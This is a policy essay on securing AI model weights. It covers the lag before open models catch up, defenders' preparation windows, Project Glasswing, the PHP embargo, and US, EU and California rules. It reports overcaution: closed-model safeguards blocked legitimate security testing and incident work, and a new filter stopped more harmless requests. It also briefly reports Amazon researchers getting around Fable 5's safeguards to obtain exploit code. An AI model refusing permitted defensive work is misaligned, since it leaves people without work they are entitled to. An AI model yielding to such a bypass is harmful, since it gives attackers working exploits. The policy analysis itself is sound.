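Like limits on open releases, stopping distillation could make weight security more valuable, because open models would take longer to catch up. In the earlier example, if they took 11 months instead of six, better security would remove four months of a thief's advantage instead of two. Lambert doubts that anyone can stop distillation while the best models are on sale, and thinks restricting chips would achieve far more. Stricter identity checks might still slow distillation, which would delay everyone waiting for the open model,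 whereas weight security delays only the thief and those he shares the file with.

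## What a few months of lead can be used for

Keeping weights secret gains time, but this justifies the effort only if somebody uses that time. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, while a new vaccine can take years. Open models have recently taken somewhere between those two periods to catch up with closed ones. How useful a few months are therefore depends on the danger and on who is working to counter it.

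### The preparation window

Defenders can prepare during the months when only closed models have a capability, as AISI pointed out. In mid-2026, that period was four to seven months for hacking.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the same gap an "adaptation buffer". Like Pilz and colleagues, she starts from the falling cost of reproducing any particular ability, noting that what takes a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can track the few companies at the frontier, but it would have to watch more people every year to keep a fixed ability from everyone. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect because of the traces in the soil.

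Toner concludes that dangerous abilities will become widely available and that society should use the time before then to become less vulnerable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from capabilities that have spread, as well as trying to control their spread. Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely, partly by locking down their weights. She doesn't oppose weight security, and she values the present arrangement, in which new models stay private and open equivalents follow later. She favours limited efforts to lengthen the delay but objects to treating it as a permanent solution.

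AISI starts the window when defenders get the closed model, while Toner starts it earlier, when experts can clearly foresee the capability. By Toner's definition, better forecasting lengthens the window without slowing any developer. Suppose experts foresee a capability *F* months before a developer finishes the first model that has it, and an equally capable open model appears *L* months after that. Defenders then have *F* + *L* months. If a thief posts the weights online *s* months after the model is finished, they have only *F* + *s*. A thief who keeps the weights to himself shortens the window only for his own victims, who don't know that it has closed.

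### Early access for defenders

The restricted release of Mythos Preview was an attempt to use the lead to fix software. Anthropic (2026) announced the scheme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Each partner uses the model to look for flaws in software it maintains. Somebody then has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, the maintainers have to write a patch, and users have to install it. All of this should happen before attackers have a model that can find the same flaw.

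The first step went very well. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects.

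| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw it rated serious | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had checked the report | 1,752 |
| Reviewers agreed that the flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because the maintainers asked for them directly.)

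The last figure partly reflects how early it was, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. If reviewers confirmed the remaining findings at the same rate as those they had checked, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If the work began in late February, when Anthropic's staff first used the model, reporting all of them at the same pace would take about 21 months. By the autumn, an open model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits.

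Users also need time to install a patch once it exists. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and by convention the finder waits about another 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. If confirming a flaw takes a month, the whole process takes about three months. In a six-month window, only flaws found in the first three months would complete this process before the window closes. Someone who stole the model at month 1 would have about two months to exploit even the flaws that defenders had found on the first day.

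More reviewers and maintainers would therefore help more than a better model for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the company's support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting the repaired software to users. Companies that fix their own code can already move faster. Business customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for them.

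### The PHP emergency

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, tested this process in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains that one of them had come up in a 2024 audit. Nobody then knew how to take over a server with it, and every proposed fix threatened to break other software or slow it down. PHP's small security team started and abandoned work on a fix several times. The team had two years with no known attack but did not finish a fix, because nobody had shown that the flaw was dangerous.

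Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that researchers at the security firm Calif found the flaws through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted AI hacking models. Calif reported them on 11 August, and the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, made the fix its top priority. The foundation shared the patch in advance with large web hosts and software distributors, under an embargo, and released it to everyone on 21 October, after defenders had worked in private for ten weeks.

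The secret came out in the last few days of the embargo. A forum user who didn't know about the embargo spread the news (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard shipped the fix to its own users before the official release, which let attackers study it while everyone else waited. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. The Foundation had also found no working exploit among those circulating the evening before.

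Some attackers had a head start. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the patches came out. But the wave of break-ins that many expected did not follow, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the same pattern late in the month. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits both the advance work with the big hosts and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The lack of mass attacks doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

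A longer embargo would have done little for the oldest servers, because PHP's developers patch only version 8.2 and later. An analysis found that of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions that no longer get updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Their owners needed to replace old software, and could have done so at any time. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation now wants companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security work.

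The case also gives a reason to guard weights, since keeping a patch private is safe only while attackers have neither the details of the flaws nor the means to find them. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. If several teams with strong models found them, a thief with an equally strong model might have found them too, during the weeks when only a few insiders had the patch. Whittaker thinks the early attackers either stole the details or discovered the flaws independently.

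### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of the summer, defenders seemed to be ahead. Martin (2026) noted in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency's account, described in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers connected automated hacking tools, originally designed for testing defences, to cheap open models or to closed ones bought through illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission.

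The attackers were quick, thorough and persistent, but they did not exploit anything new, because old weaknesses still worked. They found things like forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC judged that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and added that the tools are noisy and so easy to detect. This fits a report from early November, Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, in which the agency's head says that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, though experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

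Stolen frontier weights would add little to attacks of this kind. A gang that can use a free model to break into a company that left its keys unsecured for years has no reason to steal Anthropic's weights first. A stolen model would matter more against organisations that already have good basic security. The NCSC's reassurance may also be short-lived, since it covers only the attacks of that autumn. A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in frontier models changes the calculation for every organisation.

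Defenders also use their time less efficiently than attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that an attacker's software can detect at once whether an exploit has worked, so AI can keep trying until it succeeds. Defensive work often has no such signal, and a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Somebody has to weigh each change and answer for it, a constraint attackers don't face. An AI model might write a repair in minutes, but a hospital could still need weeks to approve it. Chismon advises organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means while automated defence matures.

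### Defences that take years

Biological attacks are harder to defend against. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter on open weights, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He thinks defending against such a weapon would take several years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, defenders who start work only when the model appears would need far more than a few months.

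Some biological defences can be put in place faster than others. Toner's suggestions range from screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment to developing a universal flu vaccine, though she says she is not an expert and offers them only as examples. Suppose experts foresee a capability 12 months before the first model has it, and a comparable open model arrives six months after that. Defenders have 18 months to prepare if the first model's weights stay secret, but 13 if someone posts them online a month after it gains the capability. The times in the table are invented.

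| Defence | Time needed | Finished in 18 months? | Finished in 13 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening rules for DNA suppliers | 9 months | Yes | Yes |
| Larger stockpile of protective equipment | 15 months | Yes | No |
| Vaccine against a whole family of viruses | 60 months | No | No |

In this example, weight security determines only whether the stockpile is ready in time. Guarding one model, however well, would not give anyone enough time to obtain the vaccine. For that, governments would have to start years earlier or limit releases to keep the capability out of open models for years. A partly filled stockpile would still save some lives, so the five extra months are more useful than the yes-or-no answers suggest. Extra time is more useful still for repairing software flaws, because each repair helps even if thousands of flaws remain.

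Toner thought in 2025 that the window to prepare for one biological danger had already opened. OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she considered this forecast clear enough to start work. Defenders who acted on it would have gained far more time than any recent lag between closed and open models would give.

Few governments have prepared on that scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes this to slow policymaking and to rules being easier to justify for AI companies than for society at large. It favours spreading defences across society because restricting access relies on a single barrier. Restricting access can still support that approach, because slow governments need more time to prepare, and securing model weights is one way to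 keep that time from being cut short.

### Who gains from broad access

If attackers will get a capability eventually, defenders might do better to have it immediately. The July letter that Nvidia published argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Its supporters can cite Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models' safeguards obstructed the work.

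Safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, when the safety group SaferAI tested models on hacking, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't finish, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing.

A developer can offer defenders the same freedom without publishing the weights. Anthropic lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards, and Calif found the PHP flaws with a restricted OpenAI model. The PHP case therefore supports the claim that defenders need strong models, but not that the models have to be open. The weakness of restricted access is that defenders must be approved first. A company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for its application to be approved, and a small hospital may never hear that such a programme exists. These programmes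 can replace open models in an emergency only if they enrol many ordinary defenders before an attack.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't, and that the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities.

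Broad access helps defenders most when one company can repair a service for all its customers at once, as a big web host can, because a defensive discovery then spreads quickly. In other cases, thousands of organisations must each install a patch or replace a machine, and attackers can learn from the patch and strike the slow ones. A delay is most useful there, provided that the slow organisations act during it. The tests that Amodei wants before release could measure what a model adds to an attack, but they are a poor guide to how fast hospitals will install patches.

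### A lead over a rival state

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe and to get through the unstable period around its arrival. With a lead of one or two months, he expects a breakneck arms race with no room for safety. He also thinks that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, which explains why neither side would feel able to stop.

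His contrast leaves out the range in between, where the present lead probably lies. Rough estimates put open models five and a half to eleven months behind, counting the time before public release, and China's own best models may be closer than that. Anthropic has postponed its next model by six weeks, which would use up about 70% of a two-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead and 8% of an 18-month one. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for that long once, but probably not several times.

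If a rival state's spy copied each new model a month after it was finished, the developer would have only a one-month lead in models, although the rival might still have less computing power. The developer could then hardly pause without falling behind. Securing weights against a state protects the developer's option to slow down, but the security has to work against the most capable attackers for years. This is much harder than keeping a model from criminals until a comparable open model is released.

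A company that spends its whole lead on building the next model faster gets no safety from it, and one that doesn't know its weights have been stolen may pause when it has no lead left. Competitors at home are another obstacle. OpenAI was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a company that stopped for six months might lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. Using a national lead for safety would probably require an agreement among the leading American developers, or a government that made them all wait.

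Toner does not extend her case for adaptation to this problem. She doubts that society can adapt to machines more capable than people the way it adapts to criminals getting new weapons, and she is more sympathetic to restricting the few actors able to build frontier models. If AI also speeds up its own development, six months may contain more progress than safety researchers can check, and a lead that looks comfortable now would be much less useful.

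## How laws and company policies tie security duties to open releases

US and EU officials have written the marginal argument into rules about model weights, and some AI companies have put versions of it in their own policies. Under these rules, a developer may have to do less to protect a closed model once somebody else publishes a better one. The US rule lasted four months, but the EU rule still applies.

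### The Diffusion Rule's floating threshold

On 13 January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced export controls on advanced chips and some closed model weights (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient or its parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany (BIS, 2025). Published weights needed no licence, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

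BIS also let developers export a closed model without a licence if training it had taken fewer operations than would be needed to train a model that matched the best published one on widely used benchmarks. The threshold could therefore "float upwards" as open models improved, in the words of ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has two closed models, one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and one with 6 × 10²⁶. Matching the best published model would take only 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the ordinary threshold of 10²⁶ applies and both closed models need an export licence. Then a company in another country publishes a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The threshold rises to that figure, and the developer can now export its smaller model anywhere without a licence, although the model hasn't changed. The larger model still needs a licence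 until an open release catches up with it.

Control over each model would thus have lasted roughly as long as the lag, which is how long it should last under the marginal argument. But BIS judged the closed model by its training compute and the open one by its abilities, which don't always match. Suppose the developer trains a third closed model with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, using an unpublished method that makes it better than any open model. It would not be controlled because it falls below the new threshold, although a thief would want it more than the other two.

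The opposite mistake was also possible. If the foreign company had trained its open model very efficiently, with only 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, BIS might have used that number as the cutoff for control. The closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have stayed under export controls even if the open model was better. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, and ArentFox Schiff thought that they might find classification troublesome.

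The rule also let companies from the listed countries keep controlled weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards similar to RAND's. They had to vet staff, store the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the whole file within six months, the company had to restrict it to a few well-defined functions. For a 5.6-terabyte file, this applied to any interface faster than about 355 kilobytes a second. BIS stated that none of these conditions applied to intentional publication, so a company that had to meet them to store a file in Brazil could post the same file online without meeting them.

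*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that such exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic, and adds that 10²⁶ operations was about double what the most advanced models had used at the time. The control would have covered few models at first, but exempting published weights doesn't make it pointless to control a closed model that is more capable than the published ones. A bigger limitation is that a licence requirement doesn't stop thieves, so only the storage conditions would have made theft harder.

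In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Rescinding it also removed the export category that BIS had created for model weights.

### The exemption in the EU Code

The European Commission published its Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies may sign the Code or show in some other way that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the underlying obligations from 2 August 2026, or a year later for models released before August 2025.

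In Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to protect their most advanced models from theft and unauthorised release until they publish or securely delete the weights. They must plan for insiders, and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This is almost exactly how RAND describes the attackers that SL3 should stop. Signatories must also plan for any other attackers they expect, so each company decides whether to prepare for a hostile state. The listed measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, background checks on staff, and barriers to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

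The Code exempts a model from these security duties if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. Because this test compares capabilities directly, a developer doesn't have to estimate how much computing power it would take to match an open model.

The exemption also compensates for a threshold that is becoming outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (society-scale risk) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Most of those models will be less capable than one anybody can download, so requiring their developers to guard them against crime syndicates would be wasteful.

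### Who compares, and on what

The Code does not set out a procedure for claiming the exemption, so in practice the developer makes the comparison itself. Surprisingly, a developer needs much stronger evidence to skip outside evaluations, a smaller concession, than to drop its protection against theft. It can skip outside evaluations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences, on tests of both general and dangerous capabilities. The developer must also allow for measurement error and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model later turns out to be unsuitable, the developer has six months to find another or meet its full obligations.

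The Code also leaves open which capabilities to compare. The scores in the next table are invented.

| Model | General knowledge | Programming | Biology | Building exploits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 60 | 58 | 22 | 40 | 45 |
| Open | 70 | 66 | 34 | 18 | 47 |

The sensible course is to compare closed and open models separately in each dangerous field and to refuse the exemption if the closed model leads in any of them. A comparison of averages could let a developer stop guarding a model that is worse overall but better at breaking into companies' computer systems, which a criminal gang would gain a great deal by stealing. Requiring the closed model to be inferior at everything would exempt hardly any models, since even slightly better Finnish would keep the full security duty in force. The Commission has some support for comparing models field by field in the Code's introduction,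 where signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of reducing systemic risks.

The example is plausible. Kimi K3 was much better at coding than at building exploits, and Moonshot then filtered cyberattack material out of K3.1 Pro's training data. If more open developers do the same, overall scores will become a worse guide to the capabilities a thief could already get by downloading an open model, and more closed models will look safer to leave unguarded than they are.

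Safeguards can also distort the comparison. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Under the Code's glossary, the comparison is between single versions of models, so a developer that tested only a version like Fable 5 might find it worse at hacking than an open model that refuses nothing. A thief could remove those safeguards, so the test should use the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, developers are already expected to give their evaluators that version for risk assessments.

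The exemption is in some ways stricter than the marginal argument requires. To qualify, a closed model must be inferior to a single open model. Suppose one open model is better than it at hacking and another is better at biology, but neither is better at both. The closed model must still be protected, even though a thief could download both open models and use each for what it does best. The duty also remains if an open model is only equally capable. This leaves some margin for error, which is useful because estimates of when an open model has caught up can differ by months.

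### California's law on unreleased weights

*California SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Even when a better open model is available, each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

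The phrase can mean the weights of an unreleased model or any weights that the developer hasn't released. Under the first reading, the duty would end when a closed model went on sale, even though its weights would still be worth stealing. The second reading is more plausible because lawmakers used a different word, "deploy", for making a model available to customers.

California's law requires developers to publish a framework describing their security practices and to follow it, but it doesn't set a level of protection. A company could therefore put an exemption like the EU's in its own framework, and California would have no obvious ground to object.

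Under SB 53, a developer assessing catastrophic risk can leave out information that the public can get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). The developer can therefore discount a dangerous recipe that is in a library book, but not one that is available only from a free AI model, so a competitor's release does not widen the exclusion. Critics who complain that every release raises the baseline for the next have asked for a rule like this.

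The law is weaker on thefts that have already happened. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death, injury or another harm on the law's list. A company that found a spy had copied its best model might not have to report the theft. If it didn't, other developers would miss a warning about a method that could also work on them.

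From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The threshold could then change over time, as the American rule's did, but it would rise as the most advanced models improved, even if nobody published any weights.

### What companies promise

Google's Frontier Safety Framework applies the marginal argument directly by letting the company recommend less security for a model that is not a large advance over less protected public ones. Anthropic gives a different reason for considering other companies. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, set out the protection models would need at each capability level, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not provide that protection in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation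 GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. GovAI lists RAND's security levels among the affected measures. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

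Google's reason concerns the benefit of security, while Anthropic's concerns its drawbacks, including the competitive disadvantage a careful company faces when others are careless. This disadvantage can be large even when the company's model is far ahead of every open one and its theft would do great harm. Anthropic's argument is a good one for rules that bind all developers, but it is a poor guide to how well a particular model needs guarding.

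Clauses of both kinds can also trigger one another. Suppose three companies have equally good closed models, and each promises strong security unless a competitor's is weaker. If one cuts its security to save money, the other two may follow, and then none is obliged to restore it first. The EU Code avoids this problem because a signatory can claim the exemption only by pointing to a downloadable model, not to a closed competitor with bad security.

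Companies may still do more than their policies require. Anthropic delayed its next model in November partly to improve the security of its weights, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Some of the companies that move the baseline most may have made no comparable promises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with the EU Code, and lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

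### The export order of June 2026

The American government next tried to control closed models with an order on 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare describes it as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. (The Trump administration had rescinded the Diffusion Rule before it could have much effect.) This time the government did not tie the control to what was freely available. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

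The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic responded that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models it named could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is correct, the reported case added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. It doesn't show what else the same trick might have made Fable 5 do, though Anthropic considered the trick narrow.

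The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had used a confidential letter to tell a single company that it now needed a licence. The essay in Harvard Law Review questions whether letting a foreigner use a model exports anything, since the user receives answers but never sees the weights. Giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as an export. The government therefore had a stronger legal basis for controlling copies of the weights than for controlling access to the service, but it had rescinded the rule written to control those copies.

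The old rule would also have caused less disruption than the June order, which shut out even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The old rule let permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries work with controlled weights regardless of nationality, and it allowed approved data centres to offer access to models over the internet.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 then returned worldwide. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but stopped harmless requests more often. It had also promised government testers earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power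 for joint research.

Commentators disagree about why the controls ended. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, sees the reversal as evidence that such controls are hard to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* emphasises Anthropic's security commitments. The commitments fit the timing better, because the comparable models were already available when the order was issued. Those models were also comparable only for the task in Amazon's report. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the order, but it was months behind the best closed models.

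No order of this kind could have reached GLM-5.2, because it came from a Chinese company and anyone could keep a copy. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, adds that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

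A government can enforce export controls on a closed model by regulating the one company that holds all the copies, but only while that company keeps the weights secure. If someone steals the weights and posts them online, an export control on them becomes as useless as one on an open model like GLM-5.2. A government that relies on such controls therefore has its own reason to care how well developers guard their weights.

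### Letting the least cautious publisher decide

Both the Diffusion Rule and the EU Code spare developers the expense of guarding models no more capable than those already openly available. But any company that publishes a strong model can reduce the security duties of every developer with weaker ones. Under the Code, the publisher need not have signed anything or tested its model for danger. The wording doesn't require the owner's consent either, so a thief who posted a stolen model online could end the duty to protect every weaker closed model.

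The exemption does little harm here, because other thieves gain little from a weaker model once the stolen one is online. It also covers only security duties. A signatory whose model is exempt must still assess the model's other risks and decide that they are acceptable before selling or publishing it, so one reckless release doesn't entitle other signatories to make equally reckless ones. The Diffusion Rule had no such check, because BIS did not restrict publication.

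The exemption also makes little difference to the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic now release new models at shorter intervals than the shortest recent estimate of how long open releases take to catch up. Such a company will nearly always have at least one model that no open release has matched, often on the same network as its older ones, so it can't safely remove its defences when the older models become exempt.

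The main danger is with companies some way behind, because a company whose models are all worse than the best open one can lawfully go without any of the protection in Commitment 6. If it then made a sudden advance, the full duty would return at once, but good security takes much longer to build. A spy who had got into the network while it was poorly protected might still have access when the new model arrives.

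The Commission could reduce this danger while keeping the exemption. Signatories already have to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk, and the Commission could use similar forecasts to end a company's exemption some months before the company expects its models to overtake open ones. It could also require a developer to submit its field-by-field comparison of the models without safeguards, and to keep its protections in place for another three months while officials check the comparison. The extra cost would be modest, since the developer would only have to maintain defences it had already built.
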